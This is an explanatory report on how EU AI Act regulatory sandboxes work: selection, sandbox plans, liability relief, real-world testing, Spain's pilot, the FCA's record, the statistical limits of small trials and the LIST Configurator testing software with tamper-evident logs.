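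The detailed rules are in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487, which the European Commission adopted on 10 November 2026. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026) reproduces its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open an EU law. According to these, sandbox projects should focus on points where the law is uncertain. For example, the AI Act treats recruitment tools as high-risk, and a start-up whose tool ranks job applications may not know what evidence would show that the tool does not discriminate.

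The start-up may have little time in the sandbox before its legal duties apply. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts from 2 August 2028. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, the start-up has four months before the December date. The authority may take three of them to decide on the application, which leaves about one month to agree on a plan and carry out the project. The Commission encourages countries to run pilots earlier.

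### Getting a place

Any provider of an AI system can apply, including a public body or a company that has not yet sold anything. Providers can also apply with a partner, such as an employer that wants to try the provider's recruitment tool. newmoney's *ΕΕ*, a Greek news report on the regulation, adds that the system must not be on the market yet, unless it has changed so much that it needs a new assessment.

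An eligible project may still not get a place, because authorities can take their own capacity into account. They consider whether the project faces a real obstacle, such as an unclear legal requirement or the lack of a test environment. They also consider its public benefit and how much others would learn from it. The start-up therefore has a stronger case if its question about discrimination applies to all recruitment tools than if it concerns only one feature of its own product.

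Sandboxes are for "innovative" systems, but the Act does not define "innovative". *From Blueprint to Reality* (2025), a study by the Brussels research institute FARI, asked which systems the sandboxes were meant for. Under the Implementing Regulation, a system can be innovative because of its technology, because it puts existing technology to a new use, or because it has a new way of meeting legal requirements or protecting people's rights. An ordinary ranking tool with an unusually good check for discrimination could therefore qualify.

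A comparison with the draft of December 2025, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), shows several changes.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Adopted recitals, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **National deadline** | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| **What makes a system innovative** | New technology or a new application | Also new compliance methods, stronger safeguards or better safety |
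| **Fees for larger companies** | Proportionate to the costs | Equal to the actual costs |
| **Fees for public bodies** | No special rule | Free apart from exceptional costs, as for small companies |
| **Common EU templates** | Authorities take them into account | Authorities apply them and depart from them only if strictly necessary |

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) wanted the selection criteria to include the sandbox plan's objectives and scope. The adopted recitals do not list these as a separate criterion and leave the objectives to the plan, which the authority and the provider agree on after selection.

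The authority has three months to tell an applicant its decision, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*. A rejected applicant has a right to know the reasons and can appeal. Small and medium-sized companies have priority and normally pay nothing, although the authority can recover exceptional costs from them if it warns them in advance.

### Agreeing a plan and working under supervision

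For the recruitment tool, the sandbox plan might include a comparison of how the tool ranks equally qualified men and women in 20,000 past applications. The authority might agree to explain which measures of fairness it would accept. The Commission's draft required every plan to include an end date, a list of the legal requirements being examined and, where the risks justified it, a procedure for serious incidents.

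The wording of the plan matters because the company's protection from fines depends on following it. A vague plan may leave the company unable to show that it complied, while a plan that is too detailed could put it in breach for a sensible change of method. The draft dealt with this by letting the two sides update the plan by agreement.

During the project, the authority helps the provider identify risks and judge whether its safeguards work. If the system processes personal data, the data protection authority must take part too. The Implementing Regulation also calls for other authorities to join where a project raises questions in their area, so a national equality body might join the recruitment project.

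The Commission encourages authorities to provide a test environment or direct participants to one, but does not guarantee this, so a company may join a regulatory sandbox and still have to build its own technical sandbox. The Act sets no fixed maximum length for a project. The length must suit the project's complexity and scale, and the authority can extend it.

Article 59 also lets some participants reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, if they are developing a system that serves a substantial public interest. The permitted areas include public health, energy sustainability, the safety of transport and critical infrastructure, and the quality of public services. The provider must need the data to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, and anonymised or synthetic data must be insufficient. The data must stay in a form of technical sandbox, a separate, isolated environment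 that only authorised people can enter. The work must not lead to decisions about the people in the data, and the provider must delete the data at the end.

A commercial recruitment tool would probably not qualify under Article 59. The start-up may be able to rely instead on Article 4a, which the Omnibus added. It lets providers use sensitive data, such as data on ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and no other data would do. The start-up would not need a sandbox place, because Article 4a also applies outside sandboxes.

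### What protection a participant gets

Article 57(12), which the Omnibus left unchanged, provides the relief to participants that follow the plan and the terms of participation, and follow the authority's guidance in good faith.

| Possible consequence | Position of a participant that meets these conditions |
|---|---|
| **Fines under the AI Act** | None for infringements during the project |
| **Fines under other laws** | None if the authority responsible for that law actively supervised the project and gave guidance on it; otherwise still possible |
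| **Compensation for damage to others** | Still due under ordinary liability law |
| **Orders to reduce a risk or stop testing** | Still possible |
| **Conformity assessment before sale** | Still necessary for a high-risk system |

The protection from AI Act fines has limited value while the start-up works only with old applications on its own computers, because it has few AI Act duties to breach. Article 2 excludes most research, testing and development from the Act until a system goes on the market or into service. That exclusion does not cover real-world testing, so the protection matters more once real applicants are involved.

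Protection under other laws may be worth more. Data protection law applies as soon as the start-up processes a real person's application. If the data protection authority supervises the project and gives guidance, and the start-up meets the conditions, the authority cannot fine it for a breach. An equality body that has the power to impose fines can still do so if it takes no part. Article 57(12) mentions only providers, so an employer that joins as a partner may not have the same protection.

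### Testing with real people

If the start-up later wants to try its tool on a live vacancy, it can do so inside the sandbox or separately under Article 60, which has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*.

Outside a sandbox, the provider sends a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, the body that checks products on sale. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the provider can treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. An overworked authority could therefore approve a test without examining it. Inside a sandbox, the authority has to agree to the testing plan because it is part of the sandbox plan. The Omnibus combined the two to simplify the procedure.

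A test under Article 60 may last up to six months. The provider can extend it for up to another six months if it first notifies the authority and explains why. The provider must also register most tests in an EU database. Qualified people must oversee the test, and the authority can inspect it without warning. If a serious incident happens, the provider must report it and reduce the risk immediately. If the provider can't reduce the risk, it must suspend or end the test.

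Participants must give informed consent. Article 61 requires the provider to tell them beforehand about the test's purpose and length, their right to refuse, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. They can leave at any time without giving a reason and have their personal data deleted. The main exception is for law enforcement, when asking for consent would make the test impossible. In that case, the test must not have any negative effect on participants.

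Consent protects job applicants only if they can refuse without harming their chances. If refusing means they can't apply, few will refuse. Consent can also skew the results, as the FCA noted about its own sandbox. The start-up might find that its tool ranks volunteers fairly without learning whether it would rank all applicants fairly.

The provider must also ensure that people can effectively reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. For a recruitment tool, letting a recruiter change the ranking afterwards isn't enough, because the employer may already have hired someone else. In a more careful test, recruiters would choose candidates before seeing the ranking, and the start-up could then compare their choices with the tool's.

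The Omnibus also widened the range of systems that can be tested outside a sandbox. Article 60 originally covered only a list of high-risk uses, including recruitment, but now also covers AI in many regulated products, such as medical devices. For another group of products, including cars, trains and aircraft, a new Article 60a lets each member state decide whether to allow real-world tests under a national framework. The framework has to include most of Article 60's conditions but not the one on reversibility. This omission is understandable, since nobody can undo a car's braking, but the remaining safeguards have to protect other people on the road, who have not consented to the test.

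The Implementing Regulation is stricter about testing these products inside a sandbox. It allows real-world tests only to the extent that the laws for each sector have incorporated the AI Act's high-risk requirements. A carmaker might therefore be able to test a system outside a sandbox before it could run the same test in one.

### Suspension and exit

If a serious risk to health, safety or fundamental rights emerges, the provider must reduce it. If no effective remedy exists, the authority can suspend the test or the whole project, temporarily or permanently. It must then inform the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees parts of the Act. The Commission's draft also let an authority suspend a project when a participant broke the plan or gave good reasons for wanting to stop.

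Suppose the recruitment tool ranks older applicants lower. If the start-up can correct this by removing a misleading item from the data, the project can continue. If it can't find the cause, the authority has grounds to end any test on live vacancies. The authority could still let the company keep testing the tool on past applications, which would not affect anyone's chances of a job.

At the end, the provider can ask for written proof of the activities it successfully carried out. The authority must also write an exit report covering the activities, results and lessons. Under the draft, the report was due within two months and had to record any serious incidents. The report can be published only if both the provider and the authority agree, so other companies with the same questions may never see it.

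The provider can use both documents to help show that its system complies with the Act. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, market surveillance authorities and notified bodies must take them "positively into account" to speed up conformity assessment "to a reasonable extent". A provider can get a presumption of conformity by following official EU standards, but not by taking part in a sandbox or presenting these documents. Under that presumption, authorities assume a product meets the rules unless they have evidence that it does not.

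The advantage also depends on who does the assessment. A medical device often has to pass an outside assessment by a notified body, which could use the exit report to avoid repeating some work. The provider of a recruitment tool assesses its own product, so the report would be more useful later, if a market surveillance authority questioned the tool.

An exit report also covers only what the project examined. If the start-up tested for discrimination between men and women, a good report is little evidence of how the tool treats disabled applicants or withstands a cyberattack. Under the Act, providers "may" use the documents, so a company with a disappointing report could leave it out of its own evidence. The draft partly addressed this by requiring the sandbox authority to give market surveillance authorities further information on request.

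### How much flexibility the Act allows

Legal scholars disagree about what a sandbox must offer, and so about how useful the EU's version is. Ranchordás defines a regulatory sandbox as one that temporarily waives or modifies rules, and the AI Act gives authorities no general power to do that. *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) lists the inability to relax legal rules among the reasons providers may not apply, along with worries about confidentiality and the lack of a presumption of conformity. The lack of waivers seems less important in light of Genicot and Guimaraes Moraes's point about prior permission, since most AI providers have no licensing requirement that an authority could relax.

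The Act's stated aims support a narrow reading, in which the authority helps a company meet the requirements but cannot reduce them. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 139*, the purpose of experimenting in a sandbox is to ensure that systems comply with the Act and other laws.

A broader reading relies on Article 57(11), under which authorities use their discretion to support innovation when applying the law to a sandbox project. This could matter where a requirement is open-ended. For example, high-risk systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and an authority could accept an unfamiliar way of measuring it. But the same provision keeps authorities within the limits of the law, so they could not exempt a high-risk system from risk management altogether once that duty applies.

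Article 76 contains a clearer exception, which lets the authority waive Article 60's limit on duration and its special protection for people who are vulnerable because of age or disability when a real-world test takes place inside a sandbox. A longer test is easy to justify for a system whose effects appear slowly. Waiving the protection for vulnerable people is harder to defend, although the authority must still agree with the provider on safeguards for health, safety and fundamental rights. The narrow reading therefore fits most of the Act better, but the text does not rule out every relaxation.

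A related dispute concerns how much freedom national authorities should have in running their sandboxes. Under Article 58, the common rules must leave them as much flexibility as possible, but participation must have the same legal effects throughout the EU. Ahern warns that national differences could lead to inconsistent interpretations of the Act and encourage companies to choose the most convenient sandbox. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) notes that the Commission insisted on consistent implementation in its draft.

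The adopted regulation makes the process more uniform by limiting departures from the common templates. This should make applications and reports easier to compare, but authorities could still reach different conclusions. For example, two authorities could use the same form and disagree about which test for discrimination is good enough. If neither exit report is public, other companies may not notice the difference.

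### The AI Office's sandbox and general-purpose models

The Omnibus allows, but does not require, the AI Office to run its own EU-level sandbox. This sandbox would cover the AI systems that only the AI Office supervises. These are systems built on a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform many different tasks) by the same company or corporate group that developed the model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. Small companies and "small mid-caps", which have just outgrown the small and medium-sized category, would have priority.

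A company that developed both a chatbot and its underlying model could therefore apply to the AI Office. If the start-up built its recruitment tool on another company's model, it would normally apply to a national sandbox. There are exceptions for sensitive sectors. For example, a system used in critical infrastructure stays with the national authorities even if one company developed both the model and the system.

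It is less clear whether a general-purpose model can enter without a system around it. The Act's definition of a sandbox, the eligibility rules and the AI Office's new power all refer to AI systems. None provides for admitting a model on its own, though none expressly excludes it. The safest interpretation is that a model can enter only as part of a system. A developer that wants to test an unreleased model without a surrounding system, as AISI did with GPT-6 Astra, could not count on admission to any of the EU's sandboxes.

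## What a supervised trial can show

A regulatory sandbox tests a system together with the people who use it and the rules that apply to it. A supervised trial of a credit-scoring tool, for example, can provide evidence on whether the tool counts as high-risk under the law, whether loan officers notice its mistakes, and how applicants respond to a refusal. It can sometimes also provide evidence on whether the rule itself needs to change. An isolated test can measure how often the tool misjudges old loan applications, but it can't answer these other questions.

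### Evidence about people and rules

A supervised trial most directly shows how the authority thinks a rule applies to one system. For example, the AI Act exempts some tools in high-risk areas from the high-risk duties if they do not materially influence decisions. Ahern calls the question of which systems qualify "vexed". Technical testing can show what a tool does, but it can't settle what "materially" means. In a sandbox, a public authority decides that after examining the system, although a court could later disagree.

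A trial can also show whether documentation and human oversight work in practice. Suppose the instructions for a hospital's monitoring system tell nurses to check every alert. They may be able to do this with five alerts a shift but not with two hundred. A laboratory test could miss this problem because the nurses would have no other patients to look after. In a working hospital, the authority can see how often staff overrule a wrong alert and whether an outsider can work out what happened from the logs.

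Real users do things that testers did not foresee. Longo, Bagni and Seferi (2025) point out in *Unboxing the complexity of the AI regulatory sandboxes’ ecosystem* that live tests give companies feedback and performance data before a full launch. A trial offers this benefit only if it includes real users, and many sandbox projects do not include them.

Sometimes a regulator uses a trial to test its own rules. In February 2026, the FCA chose four of 20 applicants to try out stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, under its proposed rules. It planned to use the findings in the final rules later that year. Such a trial can show what it costs a company to comply and whether customers understand what they are buying, whereas a simulation could show only whether a token's software works. The regulator has to check the companies' evidence, because they benefit if it concludes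 that a rule is too strict.

### Spain's pilot

Spain ran the EU's first AI regulatory sandbox as a pilot. It selected 12 high-risk systems from 44 applications and opened the sandbox on 3 April 2025. The systems Ahern lists include a credit-risk tool, a system for transcribing emergency calls, facial recognition, a tool that checks job applications and an automated telephone service for monitoring patients. Two of the 12 concerned critical infrastructure.

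The pilot cost about €4.3 million, according to Infobae's *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer 'sandbox' de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Participants first received training and advice on their legal duties. They then analysed and adapted their systems with expert advisers, and finally checked whether the systems complied with the AI Act. Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation (2026) reported that 11 of the 12 selected systems had completed the pilot when it closed on 12 June 2026.

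The ministry published its results in October. Infobae's *Once empresas someten sistemas de IA de alto riesgo* (2026) reports that the main difficulty was turning the law into internal procedures and effective controls, rather than understanding it. The most demanding areas included risk management, data governance, human oversight, technical documentation, incident handling and monitoring after sale. No isolated test could have produced this finding, which suggests that a company can read the AI Act correctly and still be far from complying with it.

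The report also found that the effort depended more on a system's complexity and maturity than on the size of the organisation. This seems to counter critics' concern that compliance will overwhelm small companies, but the evidence is limited because the pilot had only 11 systems and the selection criteria included the system's maturity and the quality of the technical file, according to the law firm ECIJA (2024). A small company that couldn't write a good technical file would have struggled to get in. It is also unclear how many small companies took part. Infobae counts 18 small and medium-sized companies and six start-ups among the applicants, but Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation (2025) had earlier given the same figures as the maximum number of participants.

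Companies outside the pilot benefited from 16 guides that Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, published in December 2025. ECIJA's *AESIA publishes 16 guidelines for implementing the European AI Regulation* (2025) divides them into introductory, technical and self-assessment guides. Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation (2025) made clear that they are not binding and do not replace the official EU standards. They are most useful while those standards are unfinished. AESIA published this first edition six months before the pilot ended, so it could not include the pilot's final lessons.

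The ministry's report concludes that sandboxes are very effective at reducing legal uncertainty. That is plausible, but the ministry was judging its own programme. A stronger study would have compared the participants with similar companies that prepared for the AI Act using only the guides or a lawyer. The pilot also provides little evidence about how the public responds to these systems, because its three phases dealt with compliance work.

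### The FCA's record

The FCA has run its sandbox for ten years, and demand is growing. The sandbox and Innovation Pathways, a service that explains how FCA rules apply to a new product, together received 130 applications in 2024 and 194 in 2025. Applications in the first half of 2026 exceeded the 2025 total, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Says Two Innovation Services Surpass 2025 Application Total* (2026). AI featured in 37% of the latest applications, up from 31% in 2025. EconoTimes notes that these figures measure demand for the services, not the results of the products.

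The closest figure to a long-term result is the survival rate. The FCA's *What we're learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026) reports preliminary research showing that around 71% of past sandbox firms were still active in September 2026. This may be a good rate, since about 70% of applications come from firms no more than two years old and young firms often fail, but it is hard to judge without the rate for similar firms that never took part. It also combines firms that joined in 2016, a decade before the count, with firms that joined only a few months before it.

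A firm may survive after abandoning the product it tested. The FCA is still investigating how many of the original products remain in use. A product that has stayed on sale for years could still have harmed some customers, so a safety study would need to look at complaints, losses and compensation.

### More funding does not mean more safety

Supporters of sandboxes often cite *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), a Bank for International Settlements study of how much money UK financial technology firms raised after entering the FCA's sandbox. Participants raised significantly more capital than comparable firms outside it, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*. Ahern suggests that investors welcome the lower regulatory risk.

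The comparison with similar firms is important because the FCA looks for promising products when it chooses participants. Investors do too, so many participants would probably have raised more money than other firms anyway. A study can match firms on age, size and earlier funding, but it is harder to match them on the quality of an idea.

According to ITPro's *The tech industry reacts to the UK’s AI Growth Lab*, the UK government's plan for the lab claims that selected companies could attract 6.6 times the funding they would otherwise receive. That would be true only if the sandbox caused the whole difference in funding between selected companies and others. If the selected companies would have raised three times as much as others without the sandbox, a 6.6-fold gap would mean that the sandbox little more than doubled their funding.

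Even a large and genuine effect on funding would not show that the products are safe. Investors look for profit, and a lending algorithm that overcharges vulnerable customers can be profitable. Speed to market does not show safety either. A company may get through the trial quickly because its product was well prepared or because the authority did not look closely.

A direct measure of a sandbox's effect would compare serious errors and customer losses after launch at sandbox firms with those at similar firms outside the sandbox. Ahern notes that there is little empirical research on any effects of sandboxes. Policymakers have also reported mixed results on whether sandboxes increase competition, one of the FCA's original aims.

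### Why a harmless trial is weak evidence

If a bank tries a credit-scoring tool on 400 real applicants for six months under supervision and finds no serious harm, that result is much too weak to show that the tool is fit for the market.

The sample is small, so even if none of the 400 applicants was seriously harmed, the rate of serious harm could be as high as 0.75% by the rule of three. At that rate, the tool would seriously harm 3,750 people if the bank used it on 500,000 applicants. The result is even weaker for minorities. If only 20 of the 400 applicants were disabled, the rate among them could be as high as 14%.

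A six-month trial may also be too short to reveal harm. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Daily FSR Update* (2026) reports that the FCA's next group of tests, on climate risk, is expected to last six months on average. A borrower who receives an unaffordable loan may not miss a payment until long after a trial of that length ends. If only a fraction *d* of the eventual harm appears during the trial, the bound for *n* applicants rises to 3/(*dn*), as it does when a grader misses some failures.

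To see how much this matters, suppose harm takes a year to appear on average and is equally likely to appear in any month after the loan, if it has not appeared already. If all 400 applicants borrow on the first day, the trial catches about 39% of the eventual cases, because

*d* = 1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.39.

The bound rises from 0.75% to about 1.9%. If applicants instead join steadily over the six months, the trial observes most of them for less time, so it catches only about 21% of cases and the bound rises to about 3.5%. Following the borrowers for another year would improve the evidence without exposing anyone new to the tool.

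Asking for consent can also skew the sample. Someone with complicated finances might refuse to let an experimental tool assess their loan application, and the tool is most likely to fail on complicated cases. The selection of companies limits what the bank's result implies about other banks, though it does not make the result less reliable for the bank itself. Spain's pilot accepted about one applicant in four and the FCA's stablecoin trial one in five, and both chose companies that seemed suitable. Even if no participant in such a programme causes harm, a less careful company with a similar product might.

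Close supervision can hide mistakes because it prevents them from causing harm. Suppose the physicians who check every prescription in the first stage of Utah's acne pilot corrected 15 out of 500, and no patient was hurt. The app would still have made mistakes in 3% of cases. A report that listed only serious incidents would leave out this error rate, which is the most useful result. The authority should also count corrections and near misses, and reduce supervision in steps to see whether the ordinary safeguards are enough.

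An authority can also miss harm that does happen. An applicant who is refused a loan because of a biased score usually has no way of knowing that bias was the reason. The authority will find the bias only if it has suitable data and someone who knows how to analyse it. A trial supervised by people who understand banking but not machine learning could end with no recorded problems even if the scores were biased.

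The 400 harmless cases make it unlikely that the tool often causes quick and visible harm under supervision. That might be enough for a tool that sorts customers' emails, where mistakes do little harm and staff can correct them, but it is not enough for a tool that decides who gets a mortgage.

Trials would support stronger conclusions if the parties agreed beforehand on what counts as a failure. The FCA plans clearer testing criteria and more tests in groups so that it can compare results across firms, according to Mondaq's *The FCA's Innovation Insights Report*. These comparisons would be most useful if firms testing similar products recorded the same kinds of error in the same way.

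Ahern reports concern about "risk-washing", in which taking part in a sandbox gives the market a false impression of safety and compliance. For example, a bank could truthfully advertise that it had tested its tool under the regulator's supervision, and many customers would probably assume the regulator had approved the tool, even if the trial had shown little. Sandbox rules could reduce this problem by requiring such advertisements to state what the trial examined and that the regulator did not approve the product.

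### How many countries are ready

The AI Act's sandboxes can provide this evidence only where they exist. Ahern sorted EU member states by their public plans for sandboxes in June 2025.

| Stage in June 2025 | Member states |
|---|---|
| **Sandbox running** | Spain |
| **Setting one up** | Croatia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland |
| **Intention declared** | Czechia, Hungary, Luxembourg, Netherlands |
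| **No detailed public plans** | 16 states, including France, Germany and Italy |

The table covers 26 of the 27 states because Greece appears in none of Ahern's categories. Most of the states with a sandbox or definite plans had already run one for financial technology, so experience seems to help. But half of the 16 states without detailed plans had also run a financial technology sandbox, so experience is not sufficient.

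When EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the deadline to August 2027, only one member state had an operating sandbox, according to The Regulatory Review. Spain, the most advanced country, ended its pilot the following month and had yet to open its next sandbox. AESIA announced further calls for applications under a draft AI law that the Spanish government had approved on 26 May.

### Whether authorities can cope

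Running a sandbox takes a rare mix of skills. Ahern points out that staff have to understand the technology, the AI Act, product safety and fundamental rights, and apply this knowledge to very different systems. They also have to coordinate with the authorities for data protection, equality and consumer protection. Companies may lose trust in the sandbox if they find that its staff cannot follow the technical details.

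Spain's €4.3 million programme cost about €390,000 for each system that finished, although the money probably paid for the guides as well. If all 27 EU member states ran a programme of the same size, they would handle about 300 systems in 14 months. Later programmes may be cheaper because they can reuse the guides, but a sandbox will still reach only a small share of providers directly.

*Learning from Practice* (2025), by the data policy think tank CIPL, recommends reserving sandboxes for new and important questions and answering simpler ones in other ways. The UK's data protection authority, for example, runs an advice service that responds to new questions within 15 working days. Such advice is sensible for a company that only needs to know how to interpret a rule, but it would not help one that needs to find out whether its human oversight works.

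Longo and colleagues propose joint sandboxes, in which several countries pool their staff and equipment. The AI Act allows joint sandboxes, which would suit small countries that cannot each hire a full team. But there are few examples to copy, and Ahern found no sign in 2025 that any member state was pursuing the idea. Companies would also need fair access to places in the sandbox and guidance in their own language. Companies outside the country that hosts the equipment may find it hard to use, so Longo and colleagues suggest compensating them with more remote access or computing power.

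### Uneven practice and business secrets

Ahern warns that companies may look for the most lenient national sandbox. An authority may be lenient to attract AI companies, or unintentionally lenient because it understands the technology poorly. The official EU standards were also unfinished when Ahern wrote, so a company could follow a sandbox authority's advice and later find that the standards required something else.

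Joint sandboxes would give companies fewer authorities to choose from, and the EU's common rules should reduce differences in procedure. CIPL suggests that countries specialise in particular sectors and recognise each other's results. Specialisation would give authorities more experience with similar systems, but if one country handled most medical AI, its mistakes would affect more countries.

Ahern accepts that competition between sandboxes may be healthy, since companies may prefer an authority that is quick and knowledgeable to one that is merely lenient. The AI Act also limits what a company gains from a lenient authority, because an exit report does not create a presumption of conformity.

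Confidentiality is another worry, because a company that takes part may have to show algorithms and trade secrets to officials who also deal with its competitors. The AI Act requires officials to keep such information confidential, and the rules of Spain's pilot made this duty permanent. But secrecy makes it harder for others to learn from a trial. Spain's general guides are a reasonable compromise because they pass on lessons without revealing how a particular product works, though other companies still cannot check whether the evidence supports the advice.

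### Why companies might stay away

Taking part is voluntary, and providers have alternatives. They can follow the official standards once they exist, pay a lawyer, hire a private testing company or ask the AI Office's planned help service. Ahern cites anecdotal evidence that large companies with good advisers may skip the sandbox because it could prolong their preparations and repeat work they have to do anyway. Some companies may also fear what the authority will find and report to the AI Office.

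This fear affects the evidence as well as the number of applicants. If providers with doubtful systems stay away, the results of sandbox projects will make AI systems in general look better prepared than they are.

Demand so far has been stronger than these objections suggest. Spain had almost four applicants for each place, and the FCA is receiving more applications. But neither case is a close guide to demand for the permanent EU sandboxes. Spain's participants received expert help in a publicly funded pilot before most of the AI Act's duties applied. The FCA can help a new firm through an authorisation process that most AI providers do not face. Delays to the EU standards should make sandboxes more attractive for a time, because providers have fewer other sources of official guidance.

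A presumption of conformity for successful participants would be a much stronger incentive. Supporters say it would avoid duplicated work, but it risks treating a short trial with few users as proof that a system meets the law. A more limited benefit is easier to justify. If an exit report documents a sound test of, say, the system's accuracy, an assessor could accept that test without repeating it and examine everything else as usual.

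Liability also puts companies off, since they must still compensate anyone they harm during a trial. Removing that duty would attract more companies but deprive injured people of compensation from them. Ahern instead suggests requiring companies to carry insurance that covers injured third parties, as the UK did for automated vehicles in 2018. Injured people could then recover their losses even if a start-up ran out of money. The premiums might still keep out some small companies, particularly those with systems so new that insurers have no claims history to base a price on.

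## Technical testing inside a supervised trial

A company can complete a regulatory sandbox without anyone running a technical test on its AI system, because the authority may only answer legal questions and review documents. EUSAIR, an EU-funded project that runs trial sandboxes ahead of the national ones, calls a sandbox project a "digital sandbox" if it also includes structured testing to produce evidence the authority has asked for. The AI Act does not use this term, and the FCA's data platform of the same name is unrelated.

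*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between controls and testing. Controls are the provider's safeguards and procedures, which an authority can inspect itself. Testing measures what the system does and usually needs outside experts. For the recruitment tool described earlier, the authority could read the start-up's procedure for correcting bias, and a tester could measure whether equally qualified men and women receive similar rankings. The authority needs both kinds of evidence because a company with a sensible procedure can still have a biased tool.

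### Dividing the work

The 2025 paper proposes how to share out the technical work.

| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| **Decide what to examine, such as fairness or robustness** | The provider and technical experts |
| **Choose suitable types of test** | Technical experts, coordinated by the authority |
| **Choose methods and tools** | Technical experts |
| **Set up the test environment and run the tests** | Technical experts, or the provider under their guidance |
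| **Write up the results** | Technical experts and the provider, for review with the authority |

The authority appoints the experts, who might come from a research centre, a private company or a notified body. A provider that already has test results can bring them to the sandbox instead of starting again, but the authority then has to judge tests that it did not plan or see.

The EU's Testing and Experimentation Facilities, where companies can test AI for a particular sector under realistic conditions, could supply both experts and equipment. Buscemi and colleagues illustrate this with an invented company whose cameras detect dangerous behaviour at road junctions. CitCom.ai, the real facility for smart cities, helps the company apply to a sandbox and then provides the experts who test the cameras. They run three rounds of tests on the company's own computers over six months, followed by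 a large simulation at a publicly supported computing centre. In practice, a facility that both helped companies apply and tested their products would have to keep the two roles separate, since it might be reluctant to fail a product it had recommended.

### The Configurator

Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator*, present open-source software for setting up this kind of testing. Most of them work at the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology (LIST). They based the software's 11 requirements on the AI Act, consultations with authorities and EU testing initiatives, and their own work as testers in a EUSAIR pilot. The requirements fall into four groups by purpose.

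| Purpose | Requirements |
|---|---|
| **Fit the tests to the system** | Adjustable tests and measures; compatibility with outside tools; a standard way to add new tests |
| **Give each party the right information** | Separate views for different roles; limits on who can see what; automatic reports for different readers |
| **Protect data and evidence** | Ability to run on the provider's premises; a record that reveals tampering; protection against cyberattack |
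| **Make results open to checking and comparison** | Open-source code; a common format and permanent storage for results |

The Configurator assembles a new test environment for each project because a hospital, a bank and a chatbot company need different tests and have different rules about who may see the data.

The user first answers a questionnaire about the system's sector, its level of risk and the people it affects. A language model turns the answers into an "AI System Card", a standard profile that the user can correct. In internal use, the model sometimes chose the wrong sector or described the affected groups too vaguely. Buscemi and colleagues have not measured how often this happens. These errors can affect the rest of the project because the card guides the choice of tests. If the card for a recruitment tool omits disabled applicants, the tester may not think to check how the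 tool treats them.

The user then selects tests from a catalogue and decides which results each person can see. The catalogue has ten testing tools so far. Some test language models for properties such as bias or resistance to attack, and others measure how well conventional machine-learning systems classify data or detect anomalies. The software converts all the results to one format, so an authority can view a bias measurement next to the findings of a manual check on the company's procedures.

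Some providers cannot let sensitive data leave their control. The Configurator is designed to run on the provider's own computers or in a cloud under suitable legal control, and to produce the same records in either place. The authority could then examine results without receiving the underlying medical or financial data. But the company being examined may control the machine that holds the evidence.

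The Configurator runs in Docker containers, which make it easy to install in different places, but none of its 11 requirements concerns containment. Its security measures mainly protect the tests and results from intruders, so anyone using it to test an agent that can attack other computers would need to isolate the agent separately.

### When a provider chooses its own tests

In the projects the Configurator is meant for, the technical tester selects the tests in consultation with the provider, and the authority can insist on a minimum set. Buscemi and colleagues acknowledge that any influence by the provider creates a conflict of interest. A provider can make its system look better without falsifying any results by leaving out a test the system might do badly on. For example, the recruitment start-up could report truthfully that its tool treats men and women equally but never check whether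 it ranks older applicants lower.

The Configurator is designed to record which tests the parties chose and list them in the final report. Buscemi and colleagues say this reduces the conflict but does not resolve it. To spot a missing test, an official must know what else the tester could have run. The catalogue helps with this, but not if nobody has added a suitable test to it.

Choosing among repeated runs can mislead as much as choosing among tests. If a system has a 20% chance of passing a test on any one run, and a provider runs it five times and reports only the best result, the chance of having a pass to report is

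1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

The authority therefore needs a record of every run, including the failures. Ideally, the sandbox plan would also set the tests, the number of runs and the pass mark before anyone sees a result. The plan could allow extra tests later, provided the report identifies them as additions.

The provider should still have a say in the choice of tests, because it often knows best where its system is weak. But the authority is better placed to set the minimum, since it does not profit from a good result. The authority isn't completely neutral, because it may want its own sandbox to look successful. It may also lack the technical knowledge to choose tests well, but it could appoint an outside expert to help.

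It also matters who checks the tests. The Configurator's team maintains all ten tools now in the catalogue, but it plans to admit outside contributions whether or not they have passed a published checklist, with a badge for those that have. Contributors can state which legal requirements a test addresses, but no public authority is yet responsible for confirming those claims. A company could pass a well-designed bias test and still not know whether the authority would accept it as evidence of compliance.

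### A record that reveals tampering

In a supervised trial, the authority needs to know whether the provider or tester has changed a result. The Configurator uses ImmuDB, a database that adds new entries without overwriting old ones and calculates a fingerprint of its contents.

The fingerprint comes from a hash function, a calculation that turns any amount of data into a short string of characters. Changing even one digit of the data gives a different string, and finding a second set of data with the same string is practically impossible. ImmuDB arranges these hashes in a Merkle tree. If H is the hash function and the log has four entries, *e*₁ to *e*₄, the database first hashes each entry. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair:

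*a* = H(H(*e*₁), H(*e*₂))

*b* = H(H(*e*₃), H(*e*₄)).

Finally, it combines these into a single "root hash":

root = H(*a*, *b*).

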